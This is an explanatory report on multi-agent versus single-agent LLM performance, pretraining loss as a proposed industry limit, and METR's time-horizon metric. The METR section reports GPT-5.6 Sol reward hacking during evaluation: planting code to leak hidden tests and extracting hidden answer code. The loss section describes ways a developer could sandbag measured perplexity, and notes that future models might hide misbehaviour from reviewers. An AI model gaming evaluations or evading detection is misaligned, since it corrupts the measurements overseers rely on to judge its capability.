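*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with teams on questions that required combining several facts. Both had the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. With a limit of 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, a single agent averaged 29.0% and multi-agent debate averaged 37.0%. At 1,000 tokens the single agent led by 41.8% to 38.8%, and at 10,000 the two were nearly level, at 42.6% and 42.0%.

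Their theoretical argument uses a result called the data processing inequality. If $Y$ is the right answer, $C$ is everything the single agent can read, and $M$ is the set of messages that a team derives from $C$, then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarizing a document for a colleague can lose information about the answer but can't add any. The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of what it reads. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, a team that worked step by step did better than the single agent. The inequality also doesn't cover agents that gather new information with tools, which the experiments left out.

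On an equal budget, a team of agents can do better or worse than a single agent. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) compares three-agent teams with a single agent on mathematics problems, under the same cap on model calls. The team running gpt-oss-120b did better than a single agent using the same model, while the team running Gemma 4 31B did significantly worse.

### When teams do help

The best recent evidence for teamwork comes from tasks with an automatic scorer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave 100 agents 12 hours each on tasks such as speeding up programs and writing computer-checked proofs. All the agents ran the same 27-billion-parameter model. In one arrangement they worked alone, and in another they formed ten teams of ten, each with a shared forum. The scorer picked the best result in both cases. The teams won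 on 10 of 12 tasks. On the one proof-writing task, the teams scored 54.8 out of 100, while the agents working alone scored 19.0.

Ten teams produce fewer results to choose from than 100 lone agents, so teams must score higher on average for their best result to be as good. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average and the best of ten about 1.5. If team scores also vary as much as lone agents' scores, the best team typically beats the best lone agent when teamwork raises the average by more than about one standard deviation. The measured rise ranged from 0.5 to 4.4 standard deviations of the lone agents' scores.

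Wang and colleagues also tried single large teams on four of the tasks, and teams of 100 scored lower than teams of 64 on all four, though with only a few runs of each size. Adding a manager made small teams worse, because workers had to wait for it and could share findings only through it. Orchestrators helped in Kim and colleagues' finance test, so a manager's value depends on the task and the setup. A developer could describe all of Wang and colleagues' arrangements as "100 agents", although their scores differed widely.

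Sometimes extra agents mainly save time, so whether a team looks more capable than a single agent depends on the deadline. In *RoboTeam* (2026), a benchmark in which models control several robot arms, a single agent and three kinds of team running GPT-6.1 Sol each completed 27 to 29 tasks, but the teams were 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast on a typical task. With a six-hour limit, the teams completed 22 or 23 tasks and the single agent completed 14.

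### GPT-5.6 Sol with four agents

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) announced the model family of that name and a setting called ultra, which runs four agents in parallel by default. The flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 without ultra and 91.9% with it. With ultra, its score also rose from 90.4% to 92.2% on BrowseComp, a web research test, and from 71.2% to 74.3% on SEC-Bench Pro, a security test. One passage of the announcement gives Sol's BrowseComp score as 92.2% without noting there that the figure comes from ultra.

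The version of Terminal-Bench that Kim and colleagues used has 86 tasks. If version 2.1 has about as many, a gain of 3.1 points amounts to roughly three tasks, which could be due to chance. Gains on all three benchmarks make chance a less likely explanation.

OpenAI acknowledges that ultra uses more tokens, so extra computation probably explains some of the improvement, though how much can't be determined from the scores alone. To measure it, one would give a single Sol agent as many tokens as the four use together, and also run four agents that don't communicate and choose among their results. Sharing between agents may well help too, since agents can often test their own work on command-line tasks. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, one team of ten beat the best of ten lone agents on 8 of 12 tasks.

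### What to state instead of an agent count

A developer should describe the whole system and what it used. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a reporting card with seven fields, which asks for much of the following:

- the model or models, and which agents can read one another's output;
- total tokens, thinking tokens, cost, elapsed time, independent attempts and tool calls, with anything unmeasured left blank;
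- the same figures for the single-agent comparison, which should have the same information, tools and checker;
- the difference in scores, with a confidence interval;
- how many team designs the developer tried before choosing this one.

A developer can claim a gain from teamwork only if the team beat a single agent that used at least as much of the chosen resource. A single agent matching the team with no more of that resource is enough to rule out a gain. The number of designs tried also matters, because the best of many can win by luck. In a simulation of 20 designs with no real advantage, failing to account for picking the best one led to a false claim of improvement 24.6% of the time.

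A useful claim about ultra would include the four agents' total tokens, cost and time per task, and the score of one Sol agent that used the same number of tokens.

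## Pretraining loss as a shared yardstick for AI companies

Pretraining loss has an advantage over a count of parameters or agents because it measures performance, specifically how well a model predicts text. AI developers have used it for years to judge their own progress, mostly in private. On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's figures and proposed using them to help set limits for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's figures twelve days later and argued that loss isn't enough by itself. The main difficulty is that loss describes a model before post-training, which can greatly change what the model can do.

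*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from the simple process of training a model to predict a very large body of text. If that's right, new abilities should mostly appear as prediction improves, whether people or AI systems do the research. Pachocki asks developers to agree on a first limit, based on "perplexity and other measurements", and on what they must achieve before crossing it (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). His example of such a requirement is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior.

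### From probabilities to perplexity

To compute the loss, a tester gives the model the start of a text and notes the probability it assigned to the token that actually comes next. The tester does this for every token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains. For a text of $T$ tokens,

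$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to token $x_t$ after reading all the tokens before it. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the logarithms are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.61. The loss is 0.84 and the perplexity is 2.32.

A loss of 0.904, roughly GPT-4o's on OpenAI's test, corresponds to a perplexity of $e^{0.904} \approx 2.47$. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.47 equally likely tokens, so it typically gives the right token a probability of about 40%.

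Pretraining loss also measures compression. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) shows that a token with probability $p$ takes at least $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so a better predictor can compress a text into a smaller file. At a loss of 0.904, the file needs about 1.3 bits per token. This is why Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor.

A model with lower loss does not always give more right answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity can favor the less accurate of two models if that model is confident enough. Suppose one model's top guess is right for 90% of tokens, with a probability of 0.6 each time, and the model gives the right token a probability of 0.3 in the other cases. Its loss is 0.58. A second model's top guess is right for only 80% of tokens, but with a probability of 0.95, and the model gives the right token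 0.2 otherwise. Its loss is 0.36, so it looks much better despite being less accurate. Such large differences in confidence may be rare among large models trained in similar ways, but the result rules out a general guarantee that lower loss means higher accuracy.

### The trend at OpenAI

OpenAI has tracked perplexity since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, the company has measured it on a fixed set of internal code that it keeps out of training. The table converts loss figures from the article to perplexity.

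| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% | GPT-4o and o1 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Models began solving open mathematics problems |
| 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% | Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

The typical probability that models assign to the right token rose by only ten percentage points from GPT-3.5 to models that solve open mathematics problems. Most tokens in a program are easy to predict, so the average probably hides much larger gains on the few that require understanding what the program does.

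In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the pretraining loss figures OpenAI had published for 13 models since GPT-3.5. They fitted two joined straight lines to loss against release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the recent one.

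The steeper line covers less than ten months, so its slope could easily change as OpenAI releases more models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Ord also points out that newer models train on more code, which could lower their loss on code without a matching gain elsewhere. Raschka would like the same chart plotted against training computation, which would help distinguish gains from better methods from gains due to more computation.

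Even if the acceleration is real, it doesn't mean capability is growing seven times as fast. OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although the newer model was far more capable. Over that period the company made most of its progress in post-training and reasoning. The slow part of the loss curve therefore understates earlier progress, and comparing the two slopes exaggerates how much overall progress has sped up.

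### Equal loss and unequal capability

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan's objection is to using it alone as the basis for a limit, and the best evidence comes from setting loss beside Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, lists these figures from Kaplan's post:

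| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scores 12 points below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but score 130, 133 and 140.

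A rough calculation suggests that better prediction could explain less than one point of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score is 10 points higher. If the lower loss produced all of that gain, o3's advantage of 0.002 over GPT-4o would be worth about 0.7 points.

Post-training made most of the difference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the training process strengthens whatever tended to produce high-scoring answers. OpenAI used it to teach o1 and o3 to reason at length before they answer. This training cannot affect pretraining loss, which testers measure before it begins. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness lets the model apply it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also credits reinforcement learning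 with much of o3's gain.

Outsiders can't recompute the AECI, so they have to take the exact size of these gaps on trust. A study of open-weight models avoids that problem, because anyone can measure the models' loss and Epoch AI publishes their scores.

### How fast capability rises at a fixed loss

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. They ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the perplexity of the pretrained network behind each one, on web text, code and miscellaneous data that appeared after the models' training data ended. He then fitted this formula to the finished models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

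$$\text{ECI} = a + b\,L + c\,t$$

Here $L$ is the loss, adjusted for differences in how models split text into tokens, and $t$ is the release date. The constant $c$ is how many more points a model scores than one released a year earlier with the same loss. Ivanov estimated $c$ at 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0.

Capability at a fixed pretraining loss rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. The first rate is about 52% of the second, with an interval from 35% to 75%. If developers had stopped lowering their loss, two years of other improvements would have produced roughly as much progress as one ordinary year.

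Loss and release date together explained 90% of the variance in scores, but a figure this high is easier to reach with a small sample in which the largest model is 125 times the size of the smallest. Ivanov also left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for his machine. The result held up under small changes of method. More drastic changes, such as using models from a single developer, moved the estimate, but it stayed within the margin of error. Measuring perplexity on code instead of web text also made little difference. This is some evidence against Ord's worry about code, though it comes from other companies' models.

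Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress if his result holds for closed models, which he is unsure of. His sample contains only reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the one-time gain from introducing reasoning, which accounts for much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3. Developers under a cap would also have a strong incentive to move money and staff from pretraining to post-training, which might speed up progress at a fixed loss. Halving is therefore best read as an optimistic estimate of the cap's effect.

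### Comparing one company with another

A common limit on pretraining loss requires comparable numbers, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't yet have. The easier obstacle to overcome is that models can use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters of code equally well, so that the negative logarithms of the probabilities they assign to the tokens add up to 200 for each model. If one tokenizer splits the code into 200 tokens and the other into 250, the average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. A rule that forbade losses below 0.9 would stop the second developer but not the first.

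Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models significantly closer to any limit. Three OpenAI employees replied that OpenAI had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment isn't hard. They are right about the arithmetic, since dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem. But Davidmanheim's complaint is more about the unfairness of a company wanting a common rule and leaving its rivals to explain why the rule needs correcting.

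OpenAI's own curve may need the same correction. The company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the possibility that the published figures don't account for the change. The newer tokenizer generally splits the same text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. Uncorrected figures would understate the improvement before 2026 and overstate the later acceleration.

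Losses are harder to compare when companies measure them on private data. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own code, and some code is much more repetitive than other code. According to oaoage, Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare the slopes of the two companies' loss curves but not their values. Comparing slopes also requires some caution, because the same improvement to a model may lower its loss more on one company's code than on the other's.

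A shared test set would help. Ivanov's study shows that one person can run the same test on many models if the models are open. For closed models, developers would have to run the test and report the results honestly, or outsiders would need access to the pretrained networks, which companies rarely release. The test text would also have to stay secret or be new each time, because a developer could otherwise train on it by accident.

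The Rupture Brief reports that neither Pachocki's post nor a later essay by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman provides for outside checks, while Kaplan's post mentions both independent testers and evaluators who work inside the companies. Giving evaluators access may not be enough to produce public evidence. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the key evidence from METR's assessment at the company. Loss figures are also commercially sensitive, and Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

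### Gaming a limit

Developers normally want their scores to look good, but under a limit on loss, a developer near the limit would want its model to look worse at predicting text than it is. This is easy to arrange. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

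A less obvious trick would work nearly as well. A company could alter a model with a loss of 0.70 so that, for 2% of tokens, it gives the right one a probability of one in a million. Those tokens would contribute $0.02 \times 13.8 \approx 0.28$, raising the total loss to about 0.96, close to GPT-3.5's. The model would predict the other 98% of tokens as well as before. An inspector who received only the average loss would not notice the trick, which would be obvious from the loss on each token.

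A developer can also cheat less openly. Kaplan warns that the mix of training data and the format of the test can change the measured loss. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks it's surely easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities a developer cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known test set would be trivial, but considers perplexity harder to game than most alternatives. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also call it gameable, though less so than a promise to write a convincing argument that a model is safe. Kaplan suggests that regulatory scrutiny might deter cheating.

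### The pressure toward reinforcement learning

A limit on pretraining loss could lead companies to behave worse even if they all obeyed it. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning can encourage reward hacking because it strengthens any shortcut that scores well. A model with mediocre pretraining and a lot of reinforcement learning could be as capable as one that broke the limit, and harder to trust.

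Lorica notes that companies could also keep researching better ways to train models during the waiting period. They could then use everything they had learned as soon as the limit rose, and loss might drop a long way in a single step. Stein-Perlman makes a similar argument against any rule that limits only the models a company trains, and he would restrict AI research itself.

Pachocki concedes much of this. Larsen and colleagues list four problems that his post names: loss is hard to compare across companies, it is not tied to tests that developers can use to decide what to do, it does not measure progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows its floor. The floor is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, the constant $E$ in the scaling law. On OpenAI's test, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.60, but only a seventh if it were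 0.20.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure performance on useful tests, and this may matter most when setting a limit on loss. Pachocki expects transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them yet. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Any limit is therefore a guess about when to be careful, extrapolated from the abilities that appeared at earlier levels.

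### Why some prefer loss to computing power

An alternative is to limit the computing power used in training, which is easier to define and harder to disguise than loss. But such a limit becomes looser as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimate that each year developers need about a sixth as much training computation to reach the same capability. If that rate continued, a developer under a fixed limit could, after two years, match a model that would take 36 times as much computation today. A limit on loss would not loosen in this way, because better pretraining methods also lower the loss.

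Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, considers perplexity a much better measure than computing power alone, but isn't sure it is the right one. Cotra calls it a natural metric to track and to base limits on. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on computing power because they also slow the experiments that lead to better methods. They disagree partly about what a limit should do, since loss better measures how good a pretrained model has become, but limiting computing power works better if the aim is to slow research.

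Larsen and colleagues judge a loss limit to be good but weaker than other proposals, and would use it as one part of a larger scheme. Kaplan also wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed publishing three figures: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures are more directly related than loss to the dangers that a limit is meant to prevent, but they are harder to define. Two careful evaluators could disagree about how much of a research project an AI performed, whereas anyone with the same model, text and tokenizer should get almost exactly the same loss.

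## METR's time horizon and the GPT-5.6 Sol result

Nobody knows what a model with a pretraining loss of 0.70 will be able to do. METR's time horizon expresses capability in a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person would need for a task. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and got estimates from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

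### From human times to a horizon

METR starts by collecting tasks that have clear instructions and a program to check the result. Most are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite it introduced in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks.

Skilled professionals then do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. About four people usually attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR lacked enough valid times and used an expert's figure instead, according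 to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

Next, METR uses a small practice set to choose a harness, then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set, with a limit on tokens and time. The checking program marks each run as a success or a failure. METR then uses language models, keyword searches and checks by staff to find runs in which the agent may have cheated, and several people review those runs and correct the scores. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

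Finally METR fits a curve to the results. If $p(t)$ is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes, the formula is

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\,\log_2 t$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A higher $\alpha$ means a more capable agent, and $\beta$ is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $q$:

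$$t_q = 2^{\left(\alpha-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)/\beta}$$

Here is an illustrative fit, with invented data for an agent that makes 100 attempts at each of five task lengths.

| Human time | 8 min | 32 min | 128 min | 512 min | 2,048 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 88 | 73 | 50 | 27 | 12 |

The best fit has $\alpha \approx 3.5$ and $\beta \approx 0.5$. At a success rate of 50% the log-odds are zero, so the horizon is $2^{3.5/0.5} = 2^7 = 128$ minutes. At 80% the log-odds are 1.39, and the horizon is $2^{(3.5-1.39)/0.5}$, or about 19 minutes. Real results are much less regular, and METR gives less weight to tasks from large groups of similar tasks.

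The two horizons are far apart for real models too. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a slope of about 0.56, and the same curve would put the 99% horizon at about 30 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the estimate.

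Toby Ord proposed a simpler rule in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, its success rate on a task that takes a human $t$ minutes is $2^{-t/h}$, where $h$ is its 50% horizon in minutes. Its 80% horizon would then be 32% of $h$. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 18% of its 50% horizon, so by METR's curve it failed more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict.

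### What the figure does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long an agent can run unaided. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent could also run for days without having a long horizon. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. METR wants long tasks that nobody can easily split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault.

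An agent's chance of success on a particular task can be far from 50%, even when the task's length matches the agent's time horizon. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Running GPT-5 once on a particular two-hour task would therefore tell someone more about whether it can do that task than its time horizon would.

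The contractors whose time METR measures are also closer to new hires than to experienced employees. They have never seen the project before, so a task that takes them two hours might take someone who knows the code much less time. The figure applies mainly to software. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

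### How cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score

METR uses "cheating" to mean reward hacking, which covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using methods the task forbids. METR (2026) gives two examples from its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

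| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimates differ so much because a moderate change in success rate changes the horizon a lot. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of one length, with two honest successes, three honest failures and five runs with cheating. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the tester discards those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. On a curve with a slope of 0.5, the horizon is about four times as long at 40% as at 20%, and 22 times as long at 70% as at 20%.

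METR normally counts cheating as failure. That probably understates what a model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success probably overstates it, because finding an answer key takes different skills from working out the answer. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. If Sol cheated mostly on tasks it could not otherwise do, discarding those runs also removed many likely failures and made the estimate too high.

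METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement, and Sol's rank depends on which one is used. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would have been far ahead of both.

Instead METR relied on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capability. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research. It therefore did not expect Sol to fully automate AI research, or to reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. This is consistent with OpenAI's report that Sol came within one point of Claude Fable 5 on the index from Artificial Analysis. Still, the reasoning is weaker than a direct test, because some of the evidence came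 from OpenAI, which also had to approve METR's post, and because a long-term trend can't rule out that one model has jumped ahead of it.

The same problem had arisen with GPT-5.4 a few months earlier, on a smaller scale. Its horizon was 5.7 hours under METR's standard rules and 13 hours when reward hacking counted as success, according to Smith's AI-generated news article, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*. The scoring rule changed GPT-5.4's result by a factor of about 2.3 and Sol's by at least 24.

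A time horizon is meant to measure capability, but these results also depend on how readily a model cheats. METR thinks that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence this tendency, so rewording an instruction might change a model's horizon even if its skills stayed the same. Reviewers can also correct only the cheating they notice, so an undetected exploit counts as a success. METR warns that if future models misbehave less visibly, they may have learned to avoid detection, so a low rate of detected cheating would not be enough to make a long horizon trustworthy.

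### Too few hard tasks

Even an honest model can be too capable for the test to measure its time horizon. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, testers need tasks both shorter and longer than that length. If a model succeeded at every task, its results would be consistent with any horizon longer than the longest tasks.

METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. In January, METR (2026) had announced a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The intervals around estimates for recent models became significantly narrower, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

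The improvement didn't last long. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). There were few very long tasks, and more of them relied on guesses of how long a human would take.

A rough calculation shows how the number of tasks affects precision. If a model succeeds on half of 31 independent tasks, the 95% margin is about plus or minus 18 percentage points. With a slope of 0.5, raising the success rate from 50% to 68% makes the horizon nearly three times as long. So 31 tasks of about 12 hours each would give a horizon range of roughly 4 to 33 hours. The actual interval for Opus 4.6 extended higher, partly because very few tasks were long enough to show where the model usually failed.

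By May the suite could no longer reliably measure the strongest models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month METR (2026) tried to find an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5 using 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set a limit. METR did see the model misread subtle instructions and, in a more open-ended research task, focus on the wrong measures of success. Based on these results and a little more evidence from Anthropic, METR judged that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend and probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

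METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2 in a similar way in the autumn. It called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. The main evidence was one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, along with a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. A judgment like this can draw on more information than a time horizon, but it is much harder for an outsider to reproduce.

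Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them takes a lot of skilled work. If four people each need 40 hours for a task, that is 160 hours of work, and some of them may fail. *BRIDGE* (2026) criticizes METR's approach for tying every benchmark to its own human study, and proposes to predict human times from how well models perform. This would require far less human work, but human time would no longer be an independent measure for judging the models, at least on tasks that no person had done.

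### The November 2026 update

On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's new results for public models. The update added tasks that should take people far longer than the earlier ones, and others that are more open-ended. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

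At that rate, time horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original seven-month doubling time. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. If a work week means 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra has already reached that higher figure, though METR measured it with different tasks.

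Models did worse where success depended on judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its employees considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than producing an evaluation METR would use.

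These tasks are closer to choosing a research direction, which matters more for automating AI research than fixing a well-described bug does. Trends on them are also harder to establish, because an expert has to read each proposed evaluation and experts may disagree, whereas a program can score a thousand runs of a programming task the same way. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects this difficulty to persist.

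### Errors in the human times

The update includes robustness checks, and nine days later ErnestScribbler (2026) published an independent set in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR's original analysis treats the human time for each task as exact, even when it comes from a few attempts or an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler included that uncertainty when estimating the horizons, which widened their intervals by 14%.

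Failed human attempts made more difference. METR's average leaves them out, so a task that one person finished in three hours and three others gave up on counts as a three-hour task. Including the failures raises the estimated length of such tasks, and the horizons of models that can do them rise by 28% to 47%. An error as large as the typical spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR has pointed out that its contractors' unfamiliarity with the projects probably makes the human times too long, whereas leaving out failures makes them too short.

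The doubling time was much more stable, moving by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes every task look half as long also halves every horizon, but it doesn't change the growth rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) had similarly argued that if the measurements were off by a factor of ten, forecasts of when AI would reach a given horizon would shift by only about two years. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at the original rate but only 12 months at the latest rate.

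An error that grows with the length of the task could still distort the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked for the data to check. If it did, a typical professional would take longer on the long tasks than METR recorded. METR would then have underestimated the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones, and the true doubling time would be shorter than its estimate.

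### The shape of the curve

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models by replacing $\log_2 t$ in the formula with a flexible curve, the same for every model, and fitting its shape to the data. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

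Their version predicted held-out results better than METR's did. It makes some of the growth since GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes, look less impressive, but they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that, unlike a thermometer, no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. Without equal units, a steady doubling of the time horizon can't show that capability itself is improving at a steady or accelerating pace. The flat stretch is an example of this problem, and flexible curves can correct for it only where there are enough tasks.

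In one of its own research notes, METR tried giving all models the same slope, $\beta$, instead of fitting a separate one for each. This improved predictions, and Nguyen and Fithian found the same on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so charting both gives no more information about progress than charting one. METR also tried flexible curves, but these did no better, probably because it fitted one to each model separately. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had affected published horizons.

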